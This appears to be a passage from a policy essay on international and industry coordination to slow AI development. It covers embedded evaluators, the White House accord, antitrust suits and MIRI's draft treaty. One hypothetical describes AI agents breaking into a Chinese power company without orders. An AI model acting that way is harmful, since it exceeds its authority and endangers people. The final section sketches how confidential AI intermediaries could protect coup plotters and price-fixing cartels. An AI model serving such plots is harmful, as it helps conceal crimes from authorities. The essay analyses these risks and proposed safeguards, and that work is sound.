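| Threshold of ten | All or nobody | 7 | – | One refusal ends the deal |
| Club with a tariff | All, once five have joined | 7 | – | Five parties have to start it, and outsiders may retaliate |

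No single party can block a club, which is its main advantage over Barrett's kind of threshold. But the club has to stop penalizing outsiders once they join, or the penalty gives them no reason to join.

### What companies and governments promised in 2026

In a July 2026 letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, senior employees of several leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

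On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026):

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

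Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. There was less agreement on slowing down. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

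Embedded evaluators presumably cost a company much less than a slowdown would, and they may help it recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. In the ten-party example, if a good reputation were worth 2.5, the net cost of joining would fall to 0.5 and a party would gain by joining even if no others did. Amodei calls this a race to the top and admits that it works best for the leading company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence to gain this influence, which pushes others to race too.

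Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. But METR, the non-profit he names as an example of an evaluator, lacks the legal powers that bank supervisors have through their regulator.

The White House accord of 29 September has more signatories but commits them to less. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. The text fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the year, and minimum internal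 standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, which may explain why six rivals could sign it. It is shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues applied to treaties. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, though President Trump called it "morally binding". In some cases, companies that break it could be penalized under ordinary consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is already investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it might have a case against a company that advertised its audits but skipped them.

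*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of September's AI incident channel and dialogue. The two are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

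The channel could matter if, say, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without anyone having ordered it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. A phone call can't settle this, since a government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident. The investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who will answer at each end.

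The scope of the November understanding on military decisions is also unclear. In the same interview, quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent said that it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes and that it covered only "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The promise is also between only two states, so either could keep autonomous weapons to use against a third country, and the other would have to trust that those weapons would never be used against it.

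| Initiative | Parties | Promise | Who observes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Senior employees of several AI companies | None, only a request for government support | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators | The evaluators | Evaluators can report it, but there is no set penalty |
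| Amodei's second and third steps | Companies in democracies, then governments | Still a proposal for common standards, limits on pace and global coordination | Embedded evaluators at companies, undecided for states | Undecided |
| White House accord, September | Six companies and President Trump | Internal controls, outside audits and board review | Company staff, auditors the company hires, and a board committee | The board committee should get it fixed, but there is no formal outside penalty |
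| US-China channel and dialogue, September | The US and Chinese governments | To discuss AI risks and communicate about incidents | Only the two governments | Nothing announced |
| Military understanding, November | Presidents Trump and Xi | To keep a human involved in major military operations | Nobody announced | Nothing announced |

None of the published accounts mentions a minimum number of parties or a penalty for outsiders. Companies have so far mostly made promises they can keep even if their rivals don't. A limit on pace that put a company at a disadvantage would need a stronger arrangement. Amodei's plan provides part of one, in which companies could say "we will slow down if the other three do" and let embedded evaluators check.

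China has a weaker reason to join. Amodei wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips and argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, these restrictions wouldn't end if China joined. The state newspaper China Daily called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

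### Competition law and pacts between companies

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk (who runs SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis (who chairs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind) publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the employees' letter. A court may well decide that endorsing an essay is not an agreement, particularly when the endorsers disagree about what slowing down involves.

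The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If they are right about the law, a company may slow down alone, which lowers its payoff by 2, but it may not sign the contract that would turn that loss into a gain.

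Much of the dispute is about how far cooperation can go before it becomes illegal. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and needed no exemption to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several experts noted that American authorities already allow companies to share information on cybersecurity. Amodei thinks that some safety conversations would need a "narrow waiver". These positions are compatible, because telling a competitor about a dangerous flaw is quite different from agreeing with it to delay new models. Such a delay resembles an agreement to limit output, which is what competition law most obviously forbids.

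Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI company, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". They have a point, because a pact that slows everyone down also protects whoever is ahead when it begins. An exemption could reduce this danger if it covered only published agreements with limits that newcomers could also accept.

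A law that set the same limits for every company would need no exemption. It would also address free riding by domestic companies and make the government responsible for punishing breaches. Amodei's second essay outlines such a law, with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the overall pace. But the law would leave companies in other countries free to catch up.

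### MIRI's treaty led by two states

Scher and his colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would cover those other countries too. It would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they expect could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

| Part | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Government | A council runs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body coordinates the checks |
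| Training | Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations are banned, runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are free |
| Chips | Members locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep all but the smallest clusters in monitored sites |
| Research | Members ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the checks, but allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars |
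| Outsiders | Members withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions, and disrupt dangerous projects if pressure fails |
| Ending | Members may lift the limits after, for example, years of proven success in making AI systems safe |

The treaty's ceiling is low enough that the Chinese company DeepSeek could not repeat the training of its R1 model, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

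The design closely resembles a Nordhaus club. Members could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while outsiders would lose access to chips. Scher and colleagues believe the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other state, or suppress dangerous projects in those that refused. They also want to keep the council small so that only a few governments have to agree to any change.

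This makes it clear who would punish a small state, but much less clear who would punish a founder. If the United States found a secret Chinese project, it could impose sanctions or restart its own development, and restarting would end the treaty. The MIRI team acknowledges that leaders might one day weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

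The most obvious objection is that neither founder wants such a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The MIRI team concedes that the political will is missing, but argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade any leader who understood it. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". In November he also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA.

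Better treaty design can't overcome that disagreement, because the disagreement is about the payoffs. In the ten-party example, a leader who thinks each member's restraint is worth 0.2 instead of 1 expects a benefit of only 2 when all ten join, at a cost of 3, so no threshold makes joining worthwhile. The draft therefore allows for a staged start, with confidence-building and transparency first. The September channel and dialogue would suit that first stage, though neither government has presented them as a step towards a halt.

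Amodei acknowledges much of the danger but considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that careful companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The MIRI team replies that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a slower race would still end badly. Much of the dispute depends on how hard that technical problem is. If an extra year or two would solve it, as Amodei hopes, a treaty lasting decades would be needlessly burdensome.

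The research ban is the most unusual part of the proposal and probably the hardest to check. The MIRI team argues that without it, better algorithms would defeat the ceiling on training. If algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, then in a little over six years a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations will match one that takes 10<sup>27</sup> today. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

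To enforce the ban, members would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to keep track of. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI systems' growing ability to build their successors was the main reason for faster progress, and interviewers would learn little from a laboratory where AI systems did most of the research. The MIRI team had warned that if developers had already trained AI that could largely automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive checks.

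Critics also worry about giving governments the power to track researchers and control computing. The MIRI team admits that governments could abuse these powers, but thinks the alternative is worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control the first superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon without a treaty. If it isn't, people would live under surveillance for years without avoiding much danger.

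Some people might find the treaty too lenient because it leaves the chips in place. A state that left the treaty could quickly start a forbidden training run, whereas if its chips and factories had been dismantled, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The MIRI team left the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, and accepts that this gives other states less time to stop a breakout.

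### Helping cartels and coups to cooperate

When some groups fail to cooperate, everyone else is better off. People planning a coup, for example, face the problem that an assurance contract solves. An officer may be willing to join only if enough others do, but asking officers to join is dangerous. If a plotter approaches 12 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that at least one reports it is 46%.

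A confidential AI intermediary could remove much of that risk. Each officer would tell it privately, "I will join if at least 11 others do", and it would reveal the names only once 12 had said so. An informer could still pretend to join, but would not learn the names until the plot had enough support to go ahead.

The same method can protect people who have good reason to fear speaking first. Callisto, an American non-profit, lets survivors of sexual assault make an encrypted record of who attacked them, and looks for others who have named the same person. Software that only counts conditional promises can't distinguish these survivors from the officers.

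Cartels would gain more from confidential monitoring. Companies that fix prices often suspect one another of secret discounts, which can break up the cartel. An AI auditor could read every company's invoices, report only whether all of them had charged the agreed price, and then erase what it had read. This would also make the cartel harder to prosecute. Competition authorities often offer leniency to the first member that confesses, but a member that had seen only one-word verdicts would have much less evidence to hand over.

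One safeguard is to publish the agreement while keeping the parties' records secret. Under an arms-control treaty, anyone can read the limits on warheads, while inspectors can protect the warheads' designs. Regulators could likewise require companies that use a confidential auditor to publish the terms of their pact and the questions the auditor would answer. AI companies with a genuine safety pact could publish their limit on training and their threshold while keeping their models secret, but a price-fixing cartel couldn't publish its terms without admitting to a crime. The rule wouldn't stop plotters who ran the software on their own machines, so police would still need informers and ordinary surveillance to find them.
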